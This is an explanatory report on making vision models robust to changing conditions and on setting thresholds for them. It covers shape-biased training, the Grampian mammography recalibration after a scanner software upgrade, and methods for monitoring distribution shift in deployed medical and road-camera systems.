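| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 62.01% |
| Repainted edge maps | 55 | 6 | 71.81% |
| Repainted edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 78.96% |

Training on edge maps increased shape-based answers more than training on repainted photographs did, but accuracy on distorted photographs fell slightly. The most robust network gave the fewest shape-based answers of the networks with additional training. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that variety in the pictures' appearance improves robustness and that shape bias is mostly a by-product. Painting styles weren't essential, since styles borrowed from other photographs worked nearly as well.

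The experiment shows that a higher shape bias isn't enough to make a network robust. Shape could still be useful in distorted pictures, since a network that learned from clean outlines may simply be unable to find the outlines in a noisy photograph.

In another experiment, the researchers froze the filters of an ordinary network and used blurred photographs to adjust only the numbers that scale and shift its features. Accuracy on blurred photographs rose from 43.0% to 77.3%. This shows that the frozen filters already extracted information that survives blur, and that the original network gave it too little weight. A supplier who knows which distortion to expect may therefore need to adjust only a small part of the model. The accuracy gain isn't a fair measure of robustness, though, because the network was tested on the same distortion it had trained on.

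### Copying how children's sight develops

Newborn babies see the world blurred, with little colour, and miss faint contrasts. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (Lu, Thorat and colleagues, 2025), the researchers collected measurements of human sight from birth to the age of 25 and turned them into a training schedule. They gave each epoch, one pass through the training pictures, an age $t$ in months and altered the pictures to match:

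- They blurred each picture according to how sharply people see at that age.
- They split the picture into patterns from coarse to fine and deleted the faint ones. The cut-off fell as the simulated child grew older.
- They mixed the colour picture with a grey copy, where $S_t$ rises from 0 for a newborn to 1 for an adult:

$$I_t = (1 - S_t)\, I_{\text{grey}} + S_t\, I_{\text{colour}}$$

The researchers tested three schedules on 1.5 million photographs in 565 categories. Ordinary training gave ResNet-50 a shape bias of 34% and an accuracy of 63.0%. The fastest schedule, four months per epoch, raised shape bias to 70% and accuracy to 65.0%. At two months per epoch, shape bias reached 83%, but accuracy was 4.3 points lower than with ordinary training. At one month per epoch, shape bias was 90%, within the range measured for people.

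Deleting faint patterns mattered most, although earlier work had concentrated on blur. Deletion alone produced a shape bias of 73%, compared with 41% for blur alone and 85% for all three changes together. Shuffling the order of the ages made the network choose shape less often, even though it saw the same range of alterations.

Lu and colleagues also used a test without conflicting textures, in which the elements of a scene together form a hidden shape. An ordinary ResNet-50 named the shape in 8.7% of the pictures, one trained on repainted photographs in 14.3%, and the one trained on the slowest schedule in 36.2%. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a much larger vision-language model that has since been replaced, named it in 21.2%. As with the visual anagrams, training on repainted photographs gave a high shape bias without much better use of overall form.

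The two-month schedule roughly doubled accuracy on photographs severely distorted by noise, blur or bad weather. This doesn't settle the dispute over shape bias, because the schedule also makes the training pictures more varied, which could itself improve accuracy. Accuracy also improved with noise and snow, which the schedule never adds, so the network hadn't simply memorised the test distortions. Many of the shape-bias figures come from a single trained copy of a network, and copies of the same network can behave differently on unusual pictures.

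### Widening the view of a finished network

Retraining a whole network takes many pictures and a lot of computing. Sawada and colleagues instead change the max-pooling layers, which keep only the strongest response in each small neighbourhood. They spread out the positions these layers compare (dilation), so each response covers a wider area. They leave the filters unchanged and train only the final classification layer on the new pictures. The table compares this method with an existing network whose filters were dilated during ImageNet training. A texture index of 1 means that smoothing away fine detail leaves the pictures unchanged.

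| Pictures | Texture index | Standard network | Dilated max-pooling | Dilated filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches | 0.999 | 54.5% | 53.6% | 57.6% |
| Silhouettes | 0.989 | 92.9% | 93.4% | 95.0% |
| Anime faces | 0.821 | 70.8% | 69.2% | 75.1% |
| Traffic signs | 0.810 | 84.7% | 86.4% | 85.8% |
| Textures | 0.709 | 46.6% | 42.9% | 46.8% |
| Dog breeds | 0.699 | 71.5% | 58.7% | 45.0% |

Sawada and colleagues recommend dilated max-pooling when the index is above 0.8. Four of their six collections exceed that threshold, but accuracy rose for only two of the four, and the researchers chose the threshold using the same six collections. The index is more useful for identifying when to avoid the change. Both dilated networks did much worse on dog breeds, which often share a body shape and differ in their coats. The dog pictures also come from ImageNet, which the standard network had already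 learned from, so part of the drop in accuracy may come from disrupting filters that suited those pictures. The researchers inferred from these accuracies that the dilated networks relied more on shape, but they didn't run a cue-conflict test.

### Learning from people's judgements of similarity

The methods so far change what a network sees. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, change what it learns to treat as similar. The journal version appeared in *Nature* in November 2025. Their method, AligNet, has three steps:

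1. They took an existing collection of human judgements in which people saw three objects and picked the odd one out. They adjusted the features of a large SigLIP model to predict these choices. Its agreement with people rose from 44.2% to 61.7%, close to the limit of 66.7% set by people's disagreement with one another.
2. This adjusted model, the teacher, judged ten million sets of three ImageNet photographs. For each set, it gave each of the three possible pairs a probability $p_i$ of being the most alike.
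3. They trained other models, the students, to give similar probabilities $q_i$, using the loss

$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{3} p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

and a penalty for moving far from their original weights.

Suppose the pictures show a lizard, a dog and a fern, and the teacher gives 80% to the lizard-dog pair, 15% to lizard-fern and 5% to dog-fern. A student that gives these pairs 20%, 70% and 10% has a loss of 0.84. If it changes its answer to 70%, 20% and 10%, the loss falls to 0.03. In one real case, a transformer had placed lizards near plants and fruit with similar textures, colours or backgrounds. After training, it placed them near other animals.

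The students then learned new tasks from a single labelled picture per class, and accuracy improved in 32 of 40 comparisons. They also did better when the test contained different subtypes from the training pictures, such as poodles instead of Dalmatians. On photographs chosen because they mislead models, accuracy rose by 5.6 points on average and by up to 9.5. On noisy or blurred pictures, it rose by only 1.8 points on average, and the SigLIP students became slightly worse. Muttenthaler and colleagues explain that the method gives models clearer concepts but doesn't help when poor image quality causes the error. It might help the deer detector with a species that is rare in the training pictures, but it is a poor choice for reducing errors caused by fog.

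### Is a model that uses human cues safer?

The evidence supports only parts of the argument that a model that relies on shape should cope with fog and snow, and that staff should be able to foresee its remaining mistakes. The argument is plausible because people rely mainly on shape and can recognise animals in these conditions.

A model can become more humanlike, more accurate and more robust at the same time. Distorting colours raised shape bias and accuracy on sketches without reducing ordinary accuracy, and the fastest developmental schedule improved all three qualities. Further increases in shape bias reduced ordinary accuracy, both in Hermann and colleagues' experiments and with the slower schedules. The edge-map networks became more humanlike but less robust.

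The argument also fails for tasks where shape is not useful evidence. A camera that checks the road for ice has no outline to detect. Interpreting aerial images of fields and stained tissue samples also depends on texture or colour, as the suppression tests showed. Training a system to rely less on those cues would make it less safe, even if its answers to cue-conflict pictures became more like people's.

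Predictable mistakes also have a drawback, because a reviewer can't correct errors that they share with the detector. Muttenthaler and colleagues add that human judgement is flawed, so matching it perfectly may not be desirable in a technical system. Using human-like cues is most likely to help where people already do the task well and the expected change damages surface detail but leaves the outline visible.

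### Choosing a training method

The authority and its supplier can start from the change they expect and work towards a method.

1. Name the change, the cue it damages and the cue that remains. Fog weakens fine texture and colour, for instance, but leaves the outlines of nearby deer.
2. Check that the remaining cue is enough. If volunteers can't recognise the deer in real foggy pictures, and a model trained on such pictures can't either, the authority needs a different sensor.
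3. Choose training that imitates the change, such as lower contrast and blur for fog, or altered colours and noise for a new camera. Keep ordinary photographs in the mixture. Train a second model for just as long without the alterations, and several copies of each, so that chance doesn't decide the comparison.
4. Measure cue use with the suppression test, and count shape and texture answers separately in any cue-conflict test.
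5. Measure missed deer on real pictures from foggy and clear nights, with both models set to give the same number of false alarms. Simulated fog isn't enough, because the model may have learned the simulation.

The training has worked if the model misses fewer deer in fog, even if its cue use hasn't changed. The authority has no reason to accept a version that has a higher shape bias but misses as many deer as before.

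A model can also improve in fog but get worse on clear nights. Suppose the old version misses 2% of deer on clear nights and 14% in fog, and the new one misses 3% and 5%. Only the new version meets a limit of 5% in each condition. But if 4% of deer cross in fog, the new version misses 3.1% of all deer, compared with 2.5% for the old one. The new version misses fewer deer overall only if more than 10% of crossings happen in fog. On a road where the share is lower, the authority may do better to keep the old version and show a general warning when it is foggy.

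## Setting decision thresholds for a new site or new equipment

Instead of retraining a model to change its scores, an operator can move the decision threshold, which changes how the system acts on each score. But a threshold that suits one camera may not suit another.

Suppose the deer detector scores pictures from 0 to 1 and the sign lights up at 0.6. The authority then fits a sharper camera, and every score rises by 0.15. The AUC stays the same because it depends only on the ranking, and deer still score higher than bushes. But bushes that used to score 0.5 now set off the sign. The detector itself hasn't changed, and a supplier could truthfully report that it separates deer from bushes as well as before. Something similar happened in a Scottish breast-screening service.

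### The Grampian mammograms

The UK's National Health Service (NHS) invites women aged about 50 to 70 for a mammogram every three years. Two people read each one, and if they disagree, a third decides. The recall rate is the share of women called back for more tests. In Grampian, in north-east Scotland, researchers ran a commercial program called Mia on stored mammograms from 55,916 screening visits between 2016 and 2019. Mia gives each examination a score from 0 to 1, and its maker, Kheiron Medical Technologies, had set the threshold for recall at 0.1117.

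At that threshold, Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women, whereas the service had recalled 5.0%. Yet Mia ranked the women well, with an AUC of 0.95. Its developers had trained and tested it on images from several manufacturers, including the maker of Grampian's machines, but nobody had evaluated it on that model of machine.

The researchers gave Kheiron 16,204 examinations from which to calculate a local threshold. The first result, 0.2938, revealed that Mia's recall rate had jumped on four of the five machines, on a different date for each. The technical data stored with the images showed that each jump coincided with an upgrade of the machine's own software from version 1.7 to 1.8. Mia's monthly recall rate was 8.3% to 13.2% with the old software and 23.8% to 38.6% with the new. The researchers therefore used two thresholds, 0.2712 before the upgrade and 0.4319 after it.

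The table shows the results for 45,444 examinations that played no part in the calibration. Routine screening had found cancer in 303 of them.

| Reader | Recall rate | Cancers flagged, out of 303 |
|---|---|---|
| Mia, supplied threshold | 48.3% | 298 (98.3%) |
| Mia, one threshold per software version | 13.0% | 277 (91.4%) |
| First human reader | 5.4% | 261 (86.1%) |

The new thresholds missed 21 more cancers and avoided 16,033 recalls, or about 760 recalls for each additional cancer missed. The model can't determine whether this is a good trade-off, because that depends on how many women the clinics can examine and how much harm a needless recall does.

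The recall rate also shows why the upgrade had such a large effect. If $\pi$ is the share of women with cancer, sensitivity the share of cancers flagged, and specificity the share of other women not flagged, then

$$\text{recall rate} = \pi \cdot \text{sensitivity} + (1-\pi)(1-\text{specificity})$$

With the two local thresholds, this gives $0.0067 \times 0.914 + 0.9933 \times 0.1245$, or about 0.006 + 0.124. Nearly all the recalled women have no cancer, so a modest rise in healthy women's scores can lead to more recalls than the clinics can handle. A hospital that checked only whether Mia still found the cancers would have missed this problem.

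Routine screening found all 303 cancers by definition, so Mia's 277 can't show whether it is better than the whole service. Interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between two screening rounds, add useful evidence because the readers had not caught them. With the local thresholds, Mia flagged 47 of 138 (34.1%). Some of these flags may be luck, since they include 15 mammograms on which experts could see no lesion even in hindsight. The recall rate of 13.0% is still above the UK limit of 9%, so the researchers suggest using Mia together with human readers.

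### What the upgrade did to the images

Human readers did no worse after the upgrade. The first reader's sensitivity rose from 85.4% to 87.9%, and specificity from 95.1% to 95.6%. Readers may have noticed the change and still judged the images as well as before, as radiologists did with soft-tissue lesions in blurred mammograms.

The researchers also did not identify the change responsible, reporting only that the upgrade included several enhancements that may affect the images. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026) retells the case and names contrast and processing changes as the cause, which goes further than the original evidence. It also describes the program as if the hospital had been using it on patients, when the program had only processed old images.

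Sharpness is another possible cause. In *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023) simulated a software update that sharpened mammograms, and this immediately shifted the balance between a network's sensitivity and specificity. Several of these researchers worked for Kheiron, but they tested a different network from Mia, so the experiment shows only that sharpening can have this effect.

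They also propose a correction that needs no diagnoses. It assumes that a woman whose score is higher than 90% of the scores on the new machine should be treated like a woman at the same position on the old one. If $F_{\text{new}}(s)$ is the share of scores on the new machine that are at most $s$, and $F_{\text{old}}$ is the same for the old machine, the corrected score is

$$s' = F_{\text{old}}^{-1}\big(F_{\text{new}}(s)\big)$$

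Suppose 90% of scores fall below 0.40 on the new machine and below 0.25 on the old one. The program then converts a score of 0.40 from the new machine to 0.25, so the old threshold works again. On one unfamiliar make of scanner, this correction raised sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 from 0.295 to 0.651. On two others, the total hardly changed because the correction raised either sensitivity or specificity about as much as it lowered the other, but it restored the intended balance between them. About 250 examinations from the new machine were enough to make the correction.

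The correction is attractive because it doesn't require knowing which women had cancer, which a hospital may wait years to learn. But it sets the new machine's recall rate equal to the old one's. If the new machine is in a clinic whose patients have more cancer, the correction removes part of that difference as though it were a fault in the images. It is safest when both machines image similar patients.

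### Three years later, on live patients

The Grampian team knew about the problem when they tested a newer version of Mia on 10,889 women in the 2023 GEMINI study. The hospital paused changes to the mammography machines during the study. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kheiron advised recalibrating first, but time and governance constraints ruled this out, so the team used thresholds derived from the older Grampian images. Mia recalled 14.6% of the women, compared with 13.0% in the earlier evaluation. The researchers suggest that natural variation or a change in the machines' software between the two studies explains the increase. The new version of Mia may also have contributed.

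Two people still read every mammogram in GEMINI. When they decided against a recall but Mia's score was above the threshold, senior readers looked again. They reviewed 1,345 examinations this way, recalled 55 women and found 11 more cancers. With a stricter threshold, they would have reviewed 896 examinations and found 10 of the 11. A service short of senior readers might reasonably choose the stricter threshold. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* describes a site that made this choice after piloting a similar scheme. The program flagged about 11% of cases for review in the pilot. The site raised the threshold before live use to fit its workload, and the program then flagged 7.4%.

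Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran a Google system alongside normal breast cancer screening at 12 London sites, without showing its results to the readers (*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*). They set the first thresholds using images from about 2016. After two weeks, the system's recall rate was 11.3% in one screening service and 12.3% in the other, against 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers, although its AUC was 0.98, the same as on the old images.

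Kelly and colleagues had decided in advance that the system's recall rate should be no more than 2 percentage points above the first reader's, and that the predicted number of cases needing a third opinion should be less than 2.5 times the usual number. They raised the thresholds to meet these limits. In the following weeks, the system's recall rate was 6.7% at the first service, exactly at the limit, and 10.0% at the second, well above it. The first reader's rate was 4.7% at both. Two weeks of data had not been enough to predict results for the next four, partly because the mix of women varied considerably from week to week.

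The services had newer machines than in 2016, and in the older images the newer of two models from the same manufacturer already had a recall rate of 10.9%, against 6.3% for its predecessor. The human readers had also become more selective. A recall target tied to their current behaviour therefore changes when their behaviour does, and it does not show which women the system recalls. Kelly and colleagues used the recall rate because it was the only result available after two weeks. Their whole trial included 73 cancers, too few to measure sensitivity precisely.

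The UK National Screening Committee does not recommend AI for NHS breast screening, according to the University of Aberdeen's *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent*. A larger trial, EDITH, is due to test it across the UK.

### When the model itself is updated

A new version of the AI can change the effect of a threshold as much as a new scanner can. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* (2026), Larsen, Lee and colleagues ran two versions of the Transpara program on the same 117,709 Norwegian examinations. Transpara scores each examination from 1 to 10, with 10 meaning high risk.

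| Examinations with a score of 10 | Version 1.7 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All examinations | 11,963 | 12,605 |
| Cancers found at screening, out of 737 | 642 | 689 |
| Interval cancers, out of 200 | 90 | 89 |

The new version is better overall. It gave a score of 10 to 47 more screen-detected cancers than the old version did, as 58 moved up to that score and 11 dropped below it. Ten of those 11 were invasive, including six of grade 3, the highest grade. In three of the 11, both radiologists had rated the images at least moderately suspicious. Among the interval cancers, 23 moved up to a score of 10 and 24 dropped below it, so the total with that score fell by only one. A hospital that sends only examinations with a score of 10 to a second reader would miss some cancers after the update that it would have caught before.

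A quality scheme can provide a faster check. The UK has long tested its mammogram readers with PERFORMS, sets of difficult cases with confirmed diagnoses. Researchers ran two consecutive versions of another product, Lunit Insight MMG, on 600 of these cases and compared their results with those of more than 1,200 human readers. The AUC was 0.93 for the old version and 0.94 for the new one, a difference that could be due to chance. Specificity was 87.4% for the old version, 88.2% for the new one and 79.0% for people, though people may recall more cases in a test they know contains many cancers.

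Such a test can catch a badly broken update within days. It is less suited to finding a small group of cancers that the new version now misses. In Norway, 1.5% of the screen-detected cancers no longer received the top score, which would be only a handful of cases in a set of 600. The test images also come from other hospitals, so a good result doesn't show that the local threshold still fits the local machines.

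### Pictures the system won't score

The system has to accept an image before a threshold can turn its score into an action. In a field study of eye screening in Thailand, published by Beede and colleagues in 2020, the system rejected some photographs as ungradable. Its standard for image quality differed from that of the clinic staff. The quality limit is in effect another threshold, and a patient whose photograph falls below it gets no result, however accurate the system is on the photographs it accepts.

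In GEMINI, Mia rejected about 10% of the examinations sent to it because they didn't meet its input rules, such as having exactly one image of each of the four standard views. Two human readers still read those examinations. De Vries and colleagues point out that the benefits they measured don't apply to these women and would look smaller across everyone who attends. An operator comparing two products should therefore count rejections as well as errors, since rejecting difficult images can raise a product's accuracy.

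### Accepting a system at a new site

A hospital or the road authority can follow much the same steps.

1. Record what produced the scores. UK hospitals must already list the version and installation date of software that helps interpret X-ray images, as the Royal College of Radiologists explains. The list should also include the software version of each scanner or camera, because that is what explained the jumps in Grampian.
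2. Run the system without showing its results to staff. *The silent trial* describes a model for obstructed kidneys in infants whose performance dropped sharply at this stage. The new patients were younger and the images looked different. Adjusting for age and for which kidney was affected helped only slightly, so a poor result here may mean that the model needs more than a new threshold.
3. Compare the scores with those from a site where the system works. Aguilar, Pacilè and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring Methodology for an AI Tool for Breast Cancer Screening*, did this at four US centres and found correlations of 0.975 to 0.998 with the reference distribution. The correlation covers all ten possible scores, so the operator should also check the share above the threshold separately.
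4. Write down the limits for misses, false alarms and refusals, then choose a threshold on one set of local pictures and test it on another. Do this for each type of equipment and each version of its software.

For the deer detector, the limits were 5% missed deer and two false alarms a night. Suppose the new camera takes 500 pictures without deer each night. Over ten nights, the limit allows 20 false alarms from 5,000 pictures, so the authority sets the threshold just above the 21st-highest score. Over another ten nights, chance alone could produce 12 or 28 false alarms at that threshold, so a slightly higher one would be wise. The authority then tests the threshold on pictures of deer. If the detector misses 12 out of 93, it exceeds the 5% limit, and lowering the threshold to catch more deer would break the limit on false alarms. In that case no threshold meets both limits, and the supplier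 has to improve the model or the camera.

### Approving an update

When the supplier offers a new version of the model, the operator should run both versions on the same stored pictures and list every case that scores above the threshold with one version and below it with the other. Someone should look at each deer or cancer that the old version detected and the new one misses. If such misses are dangerous, the operator may keep the old version until the supplier fixes the new one.

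A scanner or camera update needs the same caution, even if the model doesn't change. An operator with several machines can upgrade one and compare it with the others for a few weeks. The upgrades in Grampian happened to be staggered, which allowed this comparison and made the cause much easier to find than if all the machines had changed in one night. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends assessing the impact of such changes before switching the AI back on, with a named person responsible for approval and a plan for returning to the previous version. That plan has to include the old threshold, because restoring the old model with the new threshold would create a combination that nobody has tested.

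In the United States, a manufacturer can use a predetermined change control plan to agree on some changes to a medical AI product with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in advance. The FDA published its final recommendations for these plans in December 2024. According to *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024), manufacturers must describe how they will collect data and retrain the model, and must set up monitoring of its quality in real use. They can then release the planned updates without seeking approval again.

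This makes the hospital's own check more important, because the manufacturer may release a new version without a new regulatory decision. The hospital should ask which changes the plan allows, whether they include new thresholds, and on which scanners the manufacturer will test them. A plan limited to changes in the model would not have covered the Grampian upgrade, which changed the mammography machines but not Mia.

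## Monitoring a vision system in use

An acceptance test measures how a system performs with the equipment, software and conditions at the time. Over the following years, lenses get dirty, suppliers install updates and new diseases appear. Researchers call a difference between the images a model was developed on and those it processes in use a distribution shift. Drift detection means looking for such differences over time.

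The most direct check is to compare the system's answers with ground truth, but ground truth can be slow or expensive to get. A hospital may have to wait until the next screening round to learn which cancers the system missed, and the road authority would have to pay someone to check thousands of pictures of empty road. So operators can also watch three things that are available immediately.

| What to watch | How it works | What it costs | What it misses |
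|---|---|---|---|
| Image statistics | Track brightness, contrast, sharpness and file size | Very little computing | Changes in patterns that nobody measures |
| The model's features | Compare the numbers inside the network for recent and older images | Access to the network, and hundreds or thousands of images | Changes too small for the sample, and whether a change does harm |
| Outputs | Track the share of positive answers, the scores and the refusals | Almost nothing | Errors that cancel out, such as one more false alarm for each additional missed deer |
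| Accuracy | Compare answers with ground truth | Labelling and waiting | Failures that happen before the labels arrive, and problems in small groups |

### Two ways to misjudge a change

Staff tend to judge a change by how it looks to them, so they may ignore one that people can tolerate but that alters the model's answers. The Grampian mammography upgrade had this effect, and stronger image compression can too.

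The other error is to raise an alarm over an obvious change that doesn't make the model less accurate. The first snow of winter changes how every image looks, but a detector trained on snowy roads may work as well as before. If the authority sends an engineer after every snowfall, staff will soon stop taking the alarms seriously.

The authority can often avoid both errors by reproducing the change on old labelled pictures. It can compress them with the new setting, run the detector and count the additional misses. This takes an afternoon and doesn't depend on anyone's impression of the images. Snow is harder to reproduce convincingly, so the authority needs labelled pictures from earlier winters to test its effect.

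### Drift in real chest X-rays

Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues tested drift detection on 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a hospital group in Mississauga, Canada (*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, 2024). Their model scored each X-ray for 14 findings. Three of their detectors worked without diagnoses. One used a separate network that compresses an X-ray to 512 numbers, another used only the model's 14 scores, and the third combined the two.

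Each detector compared an older sample $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with a recent sample $y_1, \dots, y_m$ using a measure called the maximum mean discrepancy:

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \left\lVert \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varphi(x_i) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\varphi(y_j) \right\rVert^2$$

Here $\varphi$ expands each list of numbers so that the comparison also covers how widely the numbers vary and how they vary together. A program then repeatedly mixes the two samples, splits them at random and recalculates the gap. If the real gap is larger than 95% of the random ones, the detector raises an alarm.

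The COVID-19 pandemic provided a natural test. X-rays began to show a previously uncommon pattern of shadows in both lungs, while fewer patients came in with other illnesses. The combined detector, using samples of 500 X-rays, detected both the start and the end of the first wave after a delay. The model's AUC, averaged over the findings, barely changed.

The model seems to have tolerated these changes, which radiologists could plainly see, but its steady AUC doesn't prove that it was safe to use. COVID-19 wasn't one of the 14 findings, so the AUC didn't measure how well the model recognised it. An average can also hide a problem with a single finding. When Kore and colleagues changed the mix of patients from two hospital sites, the overall scores changed by less than 3%, but the scores for some individual findings changed more.

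Smaller shifts were harder to detect. The researchers replaced part of a sample of 4,000 X-rays with X-rays from a single group of patients. Replacing 5% with X-rays of patients aged 18 to 35 was enough to trigger the combined detector, but for patients over 65 it took 30%. This may be partly because young adults made up only 6% of all patients, so adding 5% nearly doubled their share. Rarity can't be the whole explanation, because the detectors were better at detecting an increase in inpatients, the largest class of patient, than an increase in outpatients, who were less common.

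Sample size also mattered. With 4,000 X-rays per sample, the combined detector responded to an increase in male patients once 40% of the sample had been replaced with X-rays of men, but with 500 it never responded. A large hospital may take 4,000 chest X-rays within days, but a small one may need months, and the model may be misreading images throughout that time.

More frequent tests shorten the delay but produce more false alarms. At the 5% level, a detector that runs once a week will raise two or three false alarms a year even if nothing changes.

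### When a detected change does no harm

A network's features can change without any effect on its answers. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, demonstrated this with two public chest X-ray networks. In each, the final layer turns a list of 1,024 features, $\mathbf{h}$, into scores $\mathbf{z}$ by multiplying it by a grid of weights $W$ and adding constants $\mathbf{b}$. If a change $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ satisfies $W\boldsymbol{\delta} = 0$, then

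$$W(\mathbf{h}+\boldsymbol{\delta})+\mathbf{b} = W\mathbf{h}+\mathbf{b}$$

and every score stays the same. There are many such changes. For the five findings in the study, 1,019 of the 1,024 independent directions in which the features can move have no effect on the scores.

The researchers made such changes to the features and ran one drift detector on the features and another on the five scores. They also altered the X-rays in 30 ways, including blur, noise, rotation and changes in brightness.

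| Change | Alarms from the features | Alarms from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 5% |
| Altered X-rays | 97% | 52% |
| Changed features, same scores | 100% | 0% |

Feature alarms therefore show that something has changed, but not that the model has become worse. For a typical alteration, about 87% of the squared size of the change in the features lay in directions that couldn't affect the five scores.

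However, the scores aren't a complete substitute. Badea and colleagues tested which measurements could predict the damage from a new type of alteration. They measured damage with the Brier score, the average of $(p-y)^2$, where $p$ is the model's probability for a finding and $y$ is 1 if the finding is present and 0 if it isn't. The shift in the average probabilities predicted the change in the Brier score with an average error of 0.0068, compared with 0.0148 for always guessing the average damage. Measurements of the features and of the raw pixels did no better than that guess. This comparison favours the probabilities somewhat, because the Brier score is calculated from them.

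The order of the methods reversed when they were used to predict the loss of AUC. Predictions from the average probabilities had errors 63% larger than those of the simple guess, while the best feature measurement had errors 43% smaller. Operators who want to know whether the model still ranks patients correctly may therefore need a different monitor from operators who rely on its probabilities.

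The alterations were simulated, and both networks had an AUC below 0.75, the researchers' own quality standard, on these X-rays. Two networks with other architectures met the standard and gave the same result for changes that left the scores unchanged. The researchers also changed these two networks' features to shift all the scores. The score detector raised an alarm for all four of the larger shifts, while the feature detector raised none. Running both detectors adds little computing time, since each needs only milliseconds for 200 images once the network has processed them.

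### A control chart for the outputs

The simplest output check is a control chart, which plots a rate over time and marks the range that chance can explain. Suppose a system normally calls 13% of cases positive and handles 500 cases a week. The standard error, the typical size of chance variation, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.13 \times 0.87}{500}} \approx 0.015$$

or 1.5 percentage points. Control charts often set the limits three standard errors from the normal rate, here at 8.5% and 17.5%. Chance alone would cross them in about one week in 370. If the rate jumps to 39%, about the highest monthly figure after the Grampian upgrade, the chart shows it in the first week.

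A slow drift from 13% to 14% stays well inside the limits. For a difference of one point to equal three standard errors, the number of cases has to be

$$n = 0.13 \times 0.87 \times \left(\frac{3}{0.01}\right)^2 \approx 10{,}000$$

which takes 20 weeks. Even then the chart would catch the drift only about half the time, because chance is as likely to push the measured rate below the limit as above it.

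The calculation assumes that the cases are independent and that the true rate is otherwise steady. In the London screening trial described earlier, the mix of women varied considerably from week to week, so an operator should check the limits against several months of its own results. The road authority should compare each month with the same month of the previous year, because deer move more in some seasons. It should also keep a separate chart for each camera, because an average across all 50 would hide one failing camera. With 50 weekly charts, there will be about seven false alarms a year by chance.

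A chart of the system's output can't show whether its positive answers are right. If the deer detector used to flag 60 deer and 5 bushes a week and now flags 50 deer and 15 bushes, the weekly total is still 65.

### Detecting unfamiliar images one at a time

A control chart can't identify which individual images staff should distrust. Some programs try to do this by scoring how unfamiliar each image is. A simple method flags an image when the model's highest class score is low. The Mahalanobis method measures how far the image's features are from the average for each class, adjusted for how much those features normally vary.

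In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) tested six such methods on aerial photographs. They trained a ResNet-18 on one collection and tested it on the same classes in another, where its accuracy fell from 98.2% to 84.4%. The unfamiliarity scores separated the two collections with an AUC of only 0.71 to 0.77. A threshold that correctly assigned 95% of the images in one collection also assigned at least 83% of the images in the other to the wrong collection.

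Comparing a whole group of images with the old collection worked better. Most methods improved as the group grew from 16 to 64 images, and one was already reliable with 16. These results cover only groups from the new collection, so they don't show how often the methods would raise false alarms on familiar images. A rescue drone may also be unable to wait for 64 images.

The experiment measured whether the methods recognise images from a new collection, not whether they recognise the model's mistakes. Suppose half the images come from each collection and a perfect detector flags every image from the new one. Based on the accuracy figures, it would catch about 90% of the model's errors. But the model would be right on 84% of the flagged images, and staff would have to review half of all images to find those errors.

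A detector that flags unfamiliar images can also miss errors on images that are familiar to the model. If a network has learned to recognise the hospital instead of the disease, an X-ray from that hospital is familiar, and the network may give a wrong answer with a high confidence score. Before buying such a detector, the authority should test it on labelled pictures from its own roads and check whether the deer the model misses receive higher unfamiliarity scores than the deer it finds. The authority can't learn this from a supplier's figure for how well the detector separates two collections of photographs.

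### Estimating accuracy with few or no labels

Some methods are meant to estimate a model's current accuracy without new labels, but they depend on an assumption about why the data changed. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a model that predicts which customers will cancel a music subscription. This model uses tables rather than images, but the same problem arises with cameras.

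The researchers simulated two causes of a fall in recorded listening, a real drop in how much customers listened and a database fault that recorded active customers as inactive. They estimated the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1, in two ways. Importance weighting takes old cases with known outcomes and gives more weight to those that resemble the new ones. Optimal transport pairs new cases with old ones, assuming that only the recorded data changed, not the outcomes.

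| Cause of the change | Error of importance weighting | Error of optimal transport | Error if one assumes no change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers listened less | 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.12 |
| Database fault | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Both | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.06 |

Each method worked only when its assumption was true. When both causes were present, both methods did worse than assuming nothing had changed. For the road authority, darker pictures might be caused by longer nights or a failing camera, and an estimate that assumes the wrong cause could be worse than no estimate.

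A small number of true labels removes much of this uncertainty. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine them with labels produced by another model, which they call synthetic labels. In its simplest form, the estimated error rate is

$$\hat{R} = \tilde{E}_{\text{unlabelled}} + \left(E_{\text{labelled}} - \tilde{E}_{\text{labelled}}\right)$$

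where $E$ is the error rate according to true labels and $\tilde{E}$ the rate according to synthetic ones. Suppose the synthetic labels indicate that the deer detector is wrong on 3% of 5,000 unlabelled pictures. A person labels another 200, on which the detector is wrong on 7% according to the person and 4% according to the synthetic labels. The synthetic labels therefore understate the error rate by 3 points, and the corrected estimate is 6%.

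The method raises an alarm when there is strong enough evidence that the average error rate since monitoring began exceeds the original rate by more than an agreed margin. The operator sets the maximum probability of a false alarm, and that limit holds however long monitoring continues and however poor the synthetic labels are. Poor labels only make the method slower to detect a real problem.

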